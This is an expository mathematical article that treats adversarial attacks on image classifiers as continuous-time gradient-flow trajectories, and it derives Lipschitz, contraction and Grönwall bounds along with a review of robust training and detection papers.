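# Adversarial Examples as Continuous-Time Trajectories, and Lipschitz Bounds on the Damage They Can Do

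## Adversarial examples, Lipschitz constants and differential equations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Typically, the attacker shifts each pixel of a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that had labelled the picture correctly now gives it another label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise is far less effective. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, their deliberate changes averaged about 0.06 per pixel and reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard to read but left accuracy at 51%.

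More than a decade later the problem remains open. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that researchers have neither agreed on a cause nor found a strong general defence. One standard network in their comparison labelled 94.78% of small test photographs correctly, but 0% once an attacker could change every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. Peng2023Robust, one of the most robust networks they examined, labelled 71.07% correctly under the same limit.

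An adversarial attack is usually a short computation that produces one altered image. It can also be described as a continuous path that starts at the original input and moves at each instant in a direction that raises the model's error, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps it near the original. Attacks can then be studied as differential equations. A Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast a function can change, limits how much damage the attack can do.

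### The classifier, its loss and the input gradient

The input x is a list of n numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so n = 150,528. A classifier computes one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Most networks convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

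The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model does on x, given the true label. The common choice is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. In the two-class example, the loss is 0.13 if the first class is the true one and 2.13 if the second is.

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker adjusts the input to raise it. With the weights and the label fixed, the loss is a function of the input only, ℓ(x). Its derivative ∇ℓ(x), the input gradient, consists of n numbers, one per coordinate, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that coordinate increases. Backpropagation, which training already uses to compute derivatives, computes all n in one backward pass.

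A high loss does not always mean a wrong answer. With two classes, the model is wrong once the loss exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, but with a thousand classes the true class can still have the top score at a much higher loss, because the remaining probability may be spread thinly over the others.

### Measuring a change

Let x₀ be the clean input and r = x − x₀ the change. The ℓ2 norm ‖r‖₂ is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. The ℓ∞ norm ‖r‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. For r = (3, −4), the ℓ2 norm is 5 and the ℓ∞ norm is 4. The two can differ much more in high dimension. Shifting all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour photograph by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 but an ℓ2 norm of 1.74.

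Every norm has a dual norm, which gives the most that a vector g can gain from a step of length one:

‖g‖\* = the maximum of g·v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1

If we measure the step in the ℓ2 norm, the best v points along g, and the dual norm is also ℓ2. If we measure it in the ℓ∞ norm, each coordinate of v can be +1 or −1 independently, so the best v has the same signs as g, and the dual norm is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values. For g = (3, −4), the ℓ2 norm is 5 and the ℓ1 norm is 7.

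### The attack problem in two forms

In the budget form, the attacker may go anywhere within a fixed distance ε:

maximise ℓ(x) subject to ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

In the penalty form there is no wall, but distance costs something:

maximise ℓ(x) − λ·d(x, x₀)

Here d is a measure of distance and λ > 0 sets its price.

The penalty form goes back to Szegedy and colleagues, who were solving a slightly different problem. They wanted the smallest r, in the ℓ2 norm, that makes the model output a chosen wrong label. Because this is hard to solve exactly, they instead minimised c|r| plus the loss for that label, and searched for a suitable c. The attacker wants low loss on the wrong label, so flipping the signs gives a penalty problem with c in place of λ. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, restate it with the squared ℓ2 distance, and Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi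 (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, also typically square the distance in their penalty. Squaring helps because the plain ℓ2 distance has no derivative at x₀, where the attack begins.

The ℓ∞ budget comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They argued that because an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, a classifier should not react to a change smaller than that in every pixel. Researchers now commonly use a budget of 8/255, eight times that limit. Distance limits are older than the ℓ∞ budget. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradient steps to lower the score of a detector for malicious PDF files, and projected the file's features back whenever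 a step exceeded a maximum distance. They also explained that an attacker would want to make more than the smallest sufficient change, because a sample that only just crosses the decision boundary fails as soon as the defender adjusts the threshold slightly.

If x\* solves the penalty problem and lies at distance ε from x₀, then it also solves the budget problem for that ε. Any other point within ε has a penalty no larger than that of x\*, so if it had a higher loss, it would be a better solution to the penalty problem, which is impossible because x\* is optimal. The converse can fail because the loss of a neural network is not concave in its input, and for some budgets no value of λ gives a solution to the budget problem. Szegedy and colleagues noted that their penalty method would be exact for convex losses but is approximate for networks.

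### Why many tiny changes add up

Take the simplest possible model, a single linear score w·x with fixed weights w. A change r moves the score by w·r. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best the attacker can do is to move every coordinate by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, rᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ), which gains

ε‖w‖₁ = ε·m·n

where m is the average absolute weight. The budget per coordinate stays put while the gain grows in proportion to n. Under an ℓ2 budget the best change points along w and gains ε‖w‖₂. Either way, the gain is ε times the dual norm of the weights.

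Suppose n = 150,528, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and ε = 8/255. Each coordinate can shift the score by at most about 0.0003, but together they can shift it by 47. Random noise is a much weaker attack. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most contributions would cancel and the typical shift would be 0.12, nearly 400 times smaller.

Goodfellow and colleagues checked the arithmetic on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly, but this claim has held up less well. If a network were linear across the whole perturbation budget, one well-chosen step would be optimal and repeating it would gain nothing, but Salvatore and colleagues point out that repeated attacks are stronger. *Computing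 Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test, in which the line from a clean image to its adversarial version crossed many separate linear pieces of the network, significantly more than a line in a random direction did.

Rival explanations also rely on small effects adding up. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so features overlap. An attacker can then activate many overlapping features slightly, and the small interferences add up to a large error in the feature that matters.

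### The fast gradient sign method

For a general model, the linear calculation still applies to a small enough neighbourhood of x₀, where ℓ(x₀ + r) ≈ ℓ(x₀) + ∇ℓ(x₀)·r. The input gradient takes the place of w. Maximising this approximation under an ℓ∞ budget gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x = x₀ + ε·sign(∇ℓ(x₀))

It requires one gradient computation. At ε = 0.1 it gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The pixels had been rescaled, so this ε is not directly comparable with 8/255.

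Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the step with a smaller size τ and recomputed the gradient each time:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + τ·sign(∇ℓ(xₖ))), starting from x₀

Clip moves any coordinate more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range, and keeps pixel values valid. On the 0-to-255 pixel scale, they used τ = 1 and, for ε = 16, twenty steps. On 50,000 photographs, iterative FGSM produced better adversarial images than the single step at budgets below 48, but the advantage disappeared above that. For a budget in another norm, projection onto the allowed ball replaces clipping. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat these attacks as projected gradient descent on the negative loss, and use it as the inner step of a training method that fits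 the weights to attacked inputs.

### Lipschitz and smoothness constants

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y

For example, f(x) = 3x has L = 3. The function x² keeps getting steeper, so it has no finite constant on the whole line, but on the interval from −1 to 1 its constant is 2. When f has several outputs, such as one score per class, a norm replaces the absolute value on the left.

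For a linear score, the Lipschitz constant L is the dual norm of w, so it depends heavily on how distance is measured. The weights in the example above give L = 3.9 for ℓ2 and L = 1,505 for ℓ∞. No perturbation of size at most ε can change the score by more than Lε. Similarly, if the dual norm of the loss's input gradient never exceeds G, the loss can change by at most G times the distance the input moves.

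Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds on L layer by layer. They stressed that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not show that any exist.

The smoothness constant β applies the same idea to the gradient:

‖∇ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(y)‖\* ≤ β‖x − y‖

For ℓ(x) = x² the gradient is 2x, so β = 2. A linear function has β = 0. In general, the error of the linear approximation behind FGSM is at most ½β‖r‖² after a change r. Many networks have no finite β because their basic unit, the ReLU, computes max(0, z), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smoother units for their method, whose guarantees need a finite β.

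### From gradient steps to a differential equation

A differential equation gives the velocity of a moving point instead of its position:

dx/dt = v(x), with x(0) = x₀

The function v is a vector field, which attaches an arrow to every location. A solution is a path x(t) that starts at x₀ and follows the arrows. We usually can't write the path as a formula, so we approximate it. The oldest method, Euler's, moves along the arrow at the current location for a short time τ, then repeats this from the new location.

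xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + τ·v(xₖ)

The equation dx/dt = x with x(0) = 1 has the exact solution eᵗ, which reaches 2.718 at t = 1. Two Euler steps of size 0.5 give 2.25, ten steps of 0.1 give 2.59, and a hundred steps of 0.01 give 2.70.

Now let the arrows be the input gradient, v(x) = ∇ℓ(x). The Euler step becomes xₖ + τ∇ℓ(xₖ), which is one step of gradient ascent on the loss. As τ shrinks to zero, this becomes the differential equation dx/dt = ∇ℓ(x), called gradient flow. An attack trajectory is the path an input follows under a differential equation built from the input gradient. The example above was one, for the loss x²/2. The variable t is the sum of the step sizes taken so far, not clock time.

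*Adversarial Attack Based on Prediction-Correction* (Wan and Huang, 2023) draws this connection for iterative FGSM, but drops the sign and the clipping. This is a substantial simplification because clipping keeps the input near x₀, and the sign function jumps whenever a coordinate of the gradient passes through zero, so the usual theory of differential equations does not cover it. *Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) keeps both, which requires an equation that allows a set of velocities at each point. The usual theory does apply with a smooth loss and a distance penalty, and Grönwall's inequality then limits how fast two nearby trajectories can separate.

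For any model and starting input, we still have to find out where the trajectory goes and how much the model's output can change along it.

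## The attack as a differential equation with a distance penalty

Gradient flow on the loss alone has nothing to keep the input near the original, but the penalty form of the attack supplies a pull. With half the squared ℓ2 distance as the penalty, the attacker's objective is

J(x) = ℓ(x) − (λ/2)‖x − x₀‖²

and gradient flow on J gives the penalised equation:

x′(t) = ∇ℓ(x(t)) − λ(x(t) − x₀), with x(0) = x₀

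Here x′(t) is the velocity dx/dt, and ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 norm unless stated otherwise. The input gradient pushes the input towards higher loss, while the term −λ(x − x₀) pulls it back towards x₀, more strongly the further it has moved. This pull is zero at the start, so the input first moves along the input gradient, and after a short time t it has moved by about t∇ℓ(x₀). With λ = 0, the equation becomes the flow that Wan and Huang relate to iterative FGSM.

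For a general distance d the equation becomes

x′(t) = ∇ℓ(x(t)) − λ∇d(x(t), x₀)

where ∇d is the derivative with respect to the moving point. Gu and Guo (2021), in *An SDE Framework for Adversarial Training, with Convergence and Robustness Analysis*, work with a penalty of this general kind. They require a convex function of the change r = x − x₀ that has its minimum, and a zero gradient, at r = 0. They replace the hard budget with a penalty because this gives the attack steps a continuous-time limit, although the equation they go on to study describes the network's weights during training. After K attack steps of size η, they find, the change is Kη times the input gradient averaged over a small batch of examples, plus terms of order η². The penalty enters only through those smaller terms, so it hardly affects a short attack.

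The requirement of a zero gradient at r = 0 rules out the plain ℓ2 distance. That penalty pulls the input toward x₀ with strength λ however close the input is, so the input never leaves x₀ if ‖∇ℓ(x₀)‖ is below λ. With the squared distance, the input starts to move whenever ∇ℓ(x₀) is nonzero.

No single paper seems to have introduced the penalised equation. It is gradient ascent in continuous time, and its basic properties follow from elementary calculus. García Trillos and García Trillos (2023), in *On adversarial robustness and the use of Wasserstein ascent-descent dynamics*, write it as part of a larger system in which the model's parameters change at the same time. Other continuous-time attacks use a different velocity or a different constraint. *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024) uses a neural network to learn the velocity, and *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) builds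 a gradient-flow attack for a fixed perturbation budget.

### When a trajectory exists

By the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, a differential equation with a Lipschitz vector field has exactly one solution from each starting point, and that solution continues for all time. In the smooth case, where the input gradient has a finite smoothness constant β, the right-hand side of the penalised equation has a Lipschitz constant of at most β + λ, so every clean input has exactly one attack trajectory.

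A continuous gradient is not enough. Suppose the input is a single number and the loss is (2/3)x^(3/2) for positive x and 0 otherwise. The input gradient is then √x for positive x, which is infinitely steep at 0. From x₀ = 0, the input can stay at 0 forever, but

x(t) = (1 − e^(−λt/2))²/λ²

also satisfies the equation, and it leaves at once.

With ReLU networks the gradient is not even continuous. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is linear and the loss is smooth, so the trajectory is well defined until it reaches the edge of that region. Then it depends on the arrows on the two sides:

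- If both carry the input across, the path continues with a corner in it.
- If they point at each other, the input is stuck on the edge, and neither arrow gives its velocity there.
- If they point apart, several paths may leave the same point.

With the loss max(0, x), the equation can have more than one solution. Starting from x₀ = 0, the input stays there if we take the slope at 0 to be 0, but it can also move right along x(t) = (1 − e^(−λt))/λ. The usual remedy is a differential inclusion, which allows a set of derivatives at each point. Weigand and colleagues use one for iterative FGSM, although they assume the loss itself is differentiable.

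The simpler solution is to change the network's activation function to the exponential linear unit (ELU), which computes z for positive z and e^z − 1 for negative z, so its slope has no jump. Sinha and colleagues use ELU in their experiments.

### Where the path goes

Since x′ = ∇J(x), the chain rule gives

dJ/dt = ∇J(x)·x′ = ‖x′‖²

so J rises whenever the input is moving. The penalty is zero at the start, where J(x₀) = ℓ(x₀), and therefore

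ℓ(x(t)) ≥ ℓ(x₀) + (λ/2)‖x(t) − x₀‖²

The loss never falls below its starting value, and an input that has travelled far must have gained a lot of loss.

The path can stop only at a rest point, where the velocity is zero:

x\* = x₀ + ∇ℓ(x\*)/λ

The total change lies along the input gradient at the end of the path. A single gradient step uses the gradient at the beginning, which can point in a quite different direction.

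If the input gradient is bounded and Lipschitz, the path stays in a bounded region, whose radius the next subsection derives. J therefore cannot increase without limit, and the velocity tends to zero. For some contrived smooth losses, the input could still drift along a curve of points where the velocity is nearly zero, without converging to any of them. A theorem of Łojasiewicz rules this out for analytic losses, which include cross-entropy on networks built from sigmoid or softplus units.

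When ∇ℓ(x₀) = 0, the only solution to the equation stays at the clean input x₀, so the attack never starts, even if a misclassified input lies close by. The gradient of cross-entropy is rarely exactly zero, but rounding can make it zero on a computer. If a two-class model scores the correct class 40 higher than the wrong one, it assigns the wrong class a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds the correct class's probability to 1, and a program that subtracts it from 1 gets a gradient of 0. Starting from a random point near x₀ helps if the flat spot is isolated, but not if the whole neighbourhood is flat.

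### How far the path can go

Write u = x − x₀ for the change so far, so that u′ = ∇ℓ(x) − λu. Multiplying by e^(λt) and integrating gives

u(t) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−λ(t−s)) ∇ℓ(x(s)) ds

The change is a running total of the input gradients along the path, with older gradients discounted exponentially. If no gradient is longer than G, then

‖x(t) − x₀‖ ≤ (G/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

The bound first grows like Gt, the distance an input covers at top speed, then levels off at G/λ. It holds without concavity, even if the input has many rest points. The argument also works in any norm, if G bounds the gradient in that norm.

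An attacker who wants to stay within a distance ε can therefore choose λ = G/ε. For the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this makes λ about 32 times the largest value any coordinate of the input gradient can take. This penalty is usually larger than necessary, since the path tends to stop well inside the limit. A hard limit lets the attacker use the full distance, but makes the differential equation harder to handle.

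### One rest point or several

For any two inputs x and y, the input gradients differ by at most β‖x − y‖, while the spring terms differ by exactly λ‖x − y‖ and oppose the separation. Hence

(∇J(x) − ∇J(y))·(x − y) ≤ −(λ − β)‖x − y‖²

If λ is greater than β, this makes J strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction by at least λ − β. J then has a single maximum and no other rest point. The trajectory therefore converges to the exact solution of the penalty problem, and its distance from that solution shrinks at least as fast as e^(−(λ−β)t). The same inequality bounds how far apart two trajectories can move.

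This makes the penalty problem much easier than the budget problem. Sinha and colleagues show that, for ReLU networks, finding the worst change within a box around the input is NP-hard. Plain gradient ascent can solve the penalty problem when the network is smooth and the penalty is heavy enough.

Using the result requires knowing β or an upper bound on it. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) derives global curvature bounds for deep networks with differentiable activation functions, and uses them to turn both attack and certification into convex problems. Sinha and colleagues suggest computing the matrix of second derivatives at each training example. This check is only approximate, because the curvature may differ further along the path.

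When λ is below β, J may have several rest points. The path can then stop at a poor one even when a much better one exists elsewhere.

### A worked example

Take a linear classifier with two classes, +1 and −1, that predicts the sign of w·x, where w = (3, 4). The correct label is +1, and the loss is the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes:

ℓ(x) = ln(1 + e^(−w·x))

Let x₀ = (0.12, 0.16), so that w·x₀ = 1. The length of w is 5, so the decision boundary is 1/5 = 0.2 away from x₀. The input gradient is −w/(1 + e^(w·x)). Its length never exceeds 5, so G = 5. The gradient changes fastest at the boundary, where its rate of change is β = ‖w‖²/4 = 6.25.

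The gradient always points along −w, so the path is a straight line towards the boundary. If s is the distance travelled,

s′ = 5/(1 + e^(1−5s)) − λs

Setting s′ to zero and solving numerically gives the end of the path for each penalty.

| λ | Final distance | Final score w·x | Result | Radius bound G/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | −0.63 | label flips | 0.50 |
| 12.5 | 0.20 | 0 | on the boundary | 0.40 |
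| 20 | 0.09 | 0.54 | no flip | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.07 | 0.66 | no flip | 0.20 |

At λ = 10, the input crosses the boundary at about t = 0.24 and settles near (−0.08, −0.10). It no longer crosses once λ reaches 12.5, because the distance penalty then pulls back at the boundary with strength 0.2λ = 2.5, which equals the length of the gradient there.

The radius bound rules out a flip only above λ = 25, twice the true threshold of 12.5. The bound is loose because it uses the gradient's maximum norm, 5, for the whole path, although the gradient is that large only deep inside the wrong class. On the correct side of the boundary, the norm never exceeds 2.5, and setting G to 2.5 gives the true threshold exactly. A local bound on the gradient can therefore give a much tighter threshold than a global one.

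From this starting point there is only one rest point for every positive λ, even though J is guaranteed to be strongly concave only above 6.25. The condition λ > β is therefore sufficient for a single rest point but not necessary. From a more confident starting point, the trajectory can miss the best solution. With the same w but w·x₀ = 4, the boundary is 0.8 away, and λ = 3 gives three rest points, at distances of 0.036, 0.77 and 1.64 from x₀. The trajectory stops at 0.036, where the label has not changed and J is only 0.02. At 1.64 the label has flipped and J is 0.18, so the best solution of the penalty problem is an adversarial example that the trajectory never reaches.

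A small change in λ can also make the end of the path jump. In the same example, the path ends at a distance of 0.18 when λ = 1.2, but at 4.35 when λ = 1.15.

### From single inputs to a guarantee over distributions

Sinha and colleagues put the penalty problem inside the training of a network. (Riccardo Volpi appears as a fourth author on the May 2020 version of their paper.) For each training example x₀ they define a robust loss

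φ(x₀) = max over x of [ℓ(x) − γ·c(x, x₀)]

where c is the cost of moving x₀ to x and γ is its price. Training alternates between an attack and a repair. The algorithm runs gradient ascent on the expression in brackets, starting from x₀, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the perturbed input. The authors used fifteen ascent steps, and training took 5 to 10 times as long as usual. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that this inner loop is a discretised differential equation. With a squared ℓ2 cost, it follows the penalised equation in Euler steps.

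The attraction of φ is that it gives a guarantee over whole data distributions. Suppose an attacker may move every data point, as long as the average cost is at most ρ. The set of distributions that the attacker can produce is a Wasserstein ball, named after the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average cost of turning one distribution into another. Sinha and colleagues use a duality theorem:

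worst average loss in the ball = min over γ ≥ 0 of [γρ + average of φ]

The easy half of the theorem follows from the definition of φ, which gives ℓ(x) ≤ φ(x₀) + γ·c(x, x₀) for every x and x₀. Averaging over the attacker's moves shows that the loss after the attack is at most the average of φ plus γρ. This holds for every γ and every attack. The harder half is proving that the best γ turns the inequality into an equality.

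A limit on the average perturbation gives the attacker more freedom than the same limit on each input, because the attacker can leave most inputs alone and perturb a few heavily. The guarantee therefore also covers an attacker who may perturb each input by at most ρ.

The guarantee depends on computing φ correctly. If gradient ascent stops at a stationary point below the global maximum, the computed φ is too small and the guarantee may be false. In the logistic example with a starting score of 4 and λ = 3, gradient ascent would give 0.02 when the true value is 0.18. Strong concavity prevents this, which is why the method needs a smooth network and a large penalty.

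A guarantee computed on n training examples holds for the underlying population only with an added error term, which shrinks like 1/√n but grows with the model's complexity. The paper acknowledges that this term may be too large for security-critical use and omits it from its plots. The bound doesn't need this term for a fixed set of test examples.

### What the experiments found

Sinha and colleagues began with points in the plane whose labels depended on distance from the origin, so the ideal boundary was a circle. Ordinary training and single-step adversarial training both produced lopsided boundaries. Their method pushed the boundary outwards, away from the more common inner class. The boundary was symmetric with ELUs but remained uneven with ReLUs, for which the theory gives no guarantee.

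They then trained a small convolutional network with ELUs on the MNIST handwritten digits. They penalised the squared ℓ2 distance without the factor of ½, so their γ corresponds to λ = 2γ here. They set γ to 0.04 times the average ℓ2 norm of an image (about 0.37), and the penalised objective was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. Every training method they compared reached at least 99% accuracy on unaltered test images. Under projected-gradient attacks in both the ℓ2 and the ℓ∞ norm, all the adversarially trained networks made fewer errors than the ordinary one, and their network made the fewest. It also had smaller input gradients near the data, which gives the attacker a smaller gradient to follow.

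In the third experiment, a reinforcement learning agent balanced a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps. To train the robust agent, the algorithm shifted the simulated states in directions that were bad for the agent, with a penalty on the distance moved. In the original environment, the robust agent and an ordinary one both came within a step of the maximum, but the robust agent lasted longer when the physics changed. It averaged 334.0 steps with a heavier pole, compared with 150.1 for the ordinary agent, 400.0 compared with 245.2 with a shorter pole, and 398.5 compared with 189.8 with stronger gravity. These results show that the training helps when conditions change, but the experiment didn't compare it with other robust methods.

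### The cost of a heavy penalty

One objection is that λ > β permits only small changes, because the path then cannot travel further than G/β, by the radius bound.

For a linear classifier with logistic loss, we can calculate which inputs the attack cannot flip when λ > β. Let m be the starting score. At the boundary, the gradient has length ‖w‖/2 and the distance penalty pulls the input back with strength λm/‖w‖, so the input crosses only if m < ‖w‖²/(2λ). Since β = ‖w‖²/4, crossing when λ > β requires m < 2. A score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88, so the trajectory cannot flip any input that the model classifies with more than 88% confidence, regardless of the scale of the weights.

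Sinha and colleagues accept the limitation and describe their method as another heuristic when the attacker's budget is large. When they halved γ on MNIST, the objective was no longer strongly concave for over 10% of the data, and the differences between the training methods became less clear. Against large attacks, especially in the ℓ∞ norm, their network did worse than networks trained directly on ℓ∞ attacks.

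Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, raise the same objection. With a light penalty, the inner problem can be hard and have several maximisers, but increasing the penalty restricts the method to distributions close to the original. They add that the method computes perturbations only for the training points, so it has to start again for each new input. Their alternative updates the model and the perturbations together in a single loop, and trains a neural network to reproduce the perturbations so that it can also perturb unseen inputs. They prove convergence for every penalty weight, under assumptions that vary with the setting.

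This solves only part of the problem, because the algorithm converges to a stationary point, and a stationary point can badly underestimate the danger, as the rest point at 0.036 does in the logistic example. Convergence makes the method usable with a light penalty, but it does not restore the guarantee.

Other researchers try to avoid getting stuck. Xu and Zhu add random noise to each step, which could carry an input past a poor rest point. One of their variants also removes badly placed copies of an input and duplicates well-placed ones. They note that if the flow's end points look unrealistic, one can stop it early without rerunning it at a different penalty. García Trillos and García Trillos also follow many copies of each data point, and give more weight to those with a higher penalised loss. They prove that, in the limit of many copies and long times, the system approaches an approximate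 Nash equilibrium, where neither the model nor the attacker can gain much by changing strategy alone. Their theorems assume bounded and Lipschitz gradients, so they don't cover ReLU networks.

### Adding a control term to detect attacks

The spring in the penalised equation is an example of what engineers call a control term, an addition to a system's velocity that steers its behaviour. Long, Lin and Yang (2024), in *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System*, use a control term to detect adversarial examples. They describe the attack as the system x′ = α∇ℓ(x), where α is a step size, and add a term u(t):

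x′ = α∇ℓ(x) + u(t)

To choose u, they use a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from a reference state and never increases if the system is stable. They choose V(x) = ‖x − x₀‖² and from it derive u = −α∇ℓ(x), computed for the label that the model predicts. For a normal input, this control term cancels the disturbance and the input stays where it is. For an adversarial input, they argue, the control term responds to the original label while the disturbance uses the wrong one, so the two no longer cancel and the input drifts.

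The argument has three weaknesses. Exact cancellation keeps V constant at any point, so nothing pulls a displaced input back. Other choices would also stop V from growing, although the paper calls exact cancellation necessary. Finally, the difference between normal and adversarial inputs depends on assuming that the control term somehow recovers the original label.

The detector computes the input gradient for the predicted label, erases the 3% of pixel values with the lowest gradients, and fills the gaps with an inpainting network. After several rounds, a logistic regression classifies the input as adversarial or normal based on how far the image and the classifier's scores have moved. None of these steps solves the differential equation. The idea is that repairs barely affect a normal image but disrupt a carefully arranged perturbation.

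Long and colleagues tested their detector on six attacks and report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the detector ranks a random adversarial input above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 50%. The detector's average AUC across the attacks was 99.83% on MNIST, 97.81% on CIFAR-10 and 94.47% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with a hundred classes. The best of seven earlier detectors on each dataset scored 97.35%, 91.10% and 93.49%.

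The detector lost its lead on unfamiliar attacks. Trained only on FGSM and tested on the other five attacks, it averaged 88.55% on CIFAR-10, or 91.07% when it used only the changes in the classifier's scores. Feature squeezing, an older method that compares the model's outputs before and after simplifying the image, reached 91.14%. Combining the score changes with feature squeezing and another earlier detector raised the average to 95.45%. None of the six attacks accounts for the detector, so these figures may be too optimistic for an attacker who knows about it and adds its output to the attack's objective.

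## How far two attack trajectories can separate

An attack trajectory depends on where it starts, which clean input the penalty pulls it towards, and which model supplies the gradient. A small change to any of these gives a different path, and Grönwall's inequality bounds how far the two paths can separate.

### Grönwall's inequality

Suppose a quantity D(t) satisfies D′ ≤ aD + b, where a and b are constants. Then

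D(t) ≤ e^(at)D(0) + b(e^(at) − 1)/a

If a = 0, the last term becomes bt. To prove the inequality, multiply D by e^(−at) and differentiate:

(e^(−at)D)′ = e^(−at)(D′ − aD) ≤ b·e^(−at)

Integrating from 0 to t gives e^(−at)D(t) − D(0) ≤ b(1 − e^(−at))/a, and multiplying by e^(at) gives the result.

The proof works for either sign of a. The bound grows exponentially if a is positive, but if a is negative, the contribution of the starting value decays to zero and the bound levels off at b/|a|. Thomas Hakon Grönwall proved a version of the inequality in 1919, and Richard Bellman generalised it in 1943.

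Below, D is always the distance between two points, at least one of which is moving. D has no derivative when the points coincide, so we differentiate √(D² + δ²) instead and let δ shrink to zero.

### Two starting points around one clean input

Attackers often run the same attack from several random points near x₀ and keep the best result. Let x(t) and y(t) be two such runs of the penalised equation, with the same model and the same x₀ in the penalty. Writing v for the right-hand side of the equation, we have

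½(‖x − y‖²)′ = (x − y)·(v(x) − v(y)) ≤ (β − λ)‖x − y‖²

The last step is the inequality that made J strongly concave for λ > β. The left side equals D·D′, so D′ ≤ (β − λ)D, and Grönwall's inequality gives

‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ e^((β−λ)t)‖x(0) − y(0)‖

The one-sided Lipschitz constant of a vector field v is the smallest number b for which

(v(x) − v(y))·(x − y) ≤ b‖x − y‖² for all x and y

For the penalised equation, the one-sided Lipschitz constant is at most β − λ. The ordinary Lipschitz constant can be as large as β + λ, because it measures the size of the difference between two velocities but not its direction. The pull −λ(x − x₀) brings any two points closer together, but it can add λ to the ordinary constant, just as a push of the same strength would.

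The one-sided and ordinary Lipschitz constants can give very different bounds. For example, with β = 5, t = 1 and no penalty, the gap can grow by a factor of e⁵, about 148. With λ = 6, the one-sided constant is −1, so the gap must shrink to at most 0.37 of its initial size. The ordinary constant is 11, which would allow the gap to grow by a factor of about 60,000. A bound based on the ordinary constant gets looser as the penalty gets stronger, when it should get tighter.

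Every Lipschitz function satisfies the one-sided condition with the same constant, but the converse is false, as *From Contraction Theory to Fixed Point Algorithms on Riemannian and Non-Euclidean Spaces* (2021) points out. In one dimension, the one-sided constant of a differentiable function is its largest slope. The function −x³ therefore has a one-sided constant of 0, although it has no finite ordinary Lipschitz constant.

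A system with a negative one-sided constant is called contracting. Any two trajectories of such a system approach each other exponentially, and all of them converge to a single rest point, as Davydov and Bullo (2024) describe in their survey, *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*. They also note that gradient descent contracts exactly when the function is strongly convex, so the trajectories of an attacker climbing J contract exactly when J is strongly concave.

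Only the upward curvature of the loss therefore drives trajectories apart. The constant β bounds curvature in both directions, so if the loss curves downwards more sharply than upwards, a penalty somewhat below β is enough for contraction.

When λ exceeds β, every restart ends at the same point, so one run is enough. With a lighter penalty, the endpoint can depend on where the run starts. In the logistic example with a starting score of 4 and λ = 3, the middle of the three rest points repels, so two runs that start on opposite sides of it end 1.6 apart, however close together they began.

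### Two clean inputs

Now let there be two clean inputs, x₀ and y₀, such as two nearly identical photographs of the same object. They must share a true label, because the label is part of ℓ. Each trajectory starts at its own clean input and the penalty pulls it back there. The difference between the two pulls is −λ(x − y) + λ(x₀ − y₀), so with D₀ = ‖x₀ − y₀‖,

D′ ≤ (β − λ)D + λD₀

For λ > β, Grönwall's inequality gives

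D(t) ≤ D₀·[λ − β·e^(−(λ−β)t)]/(λ − β)

The bound starts at D₀ and rises towards λD₀/(λ − β). With β = 5, the end points can be up to 6 times as far apart as the clean inputs when λ = 6, twice as far when λ = 10, and 1.1 times as far when λ = 50. Contraction brings together trajectories that share a penalty centre, but these two have different centres, so it does not guarantee that the attacked photographs are more alike than the originals.

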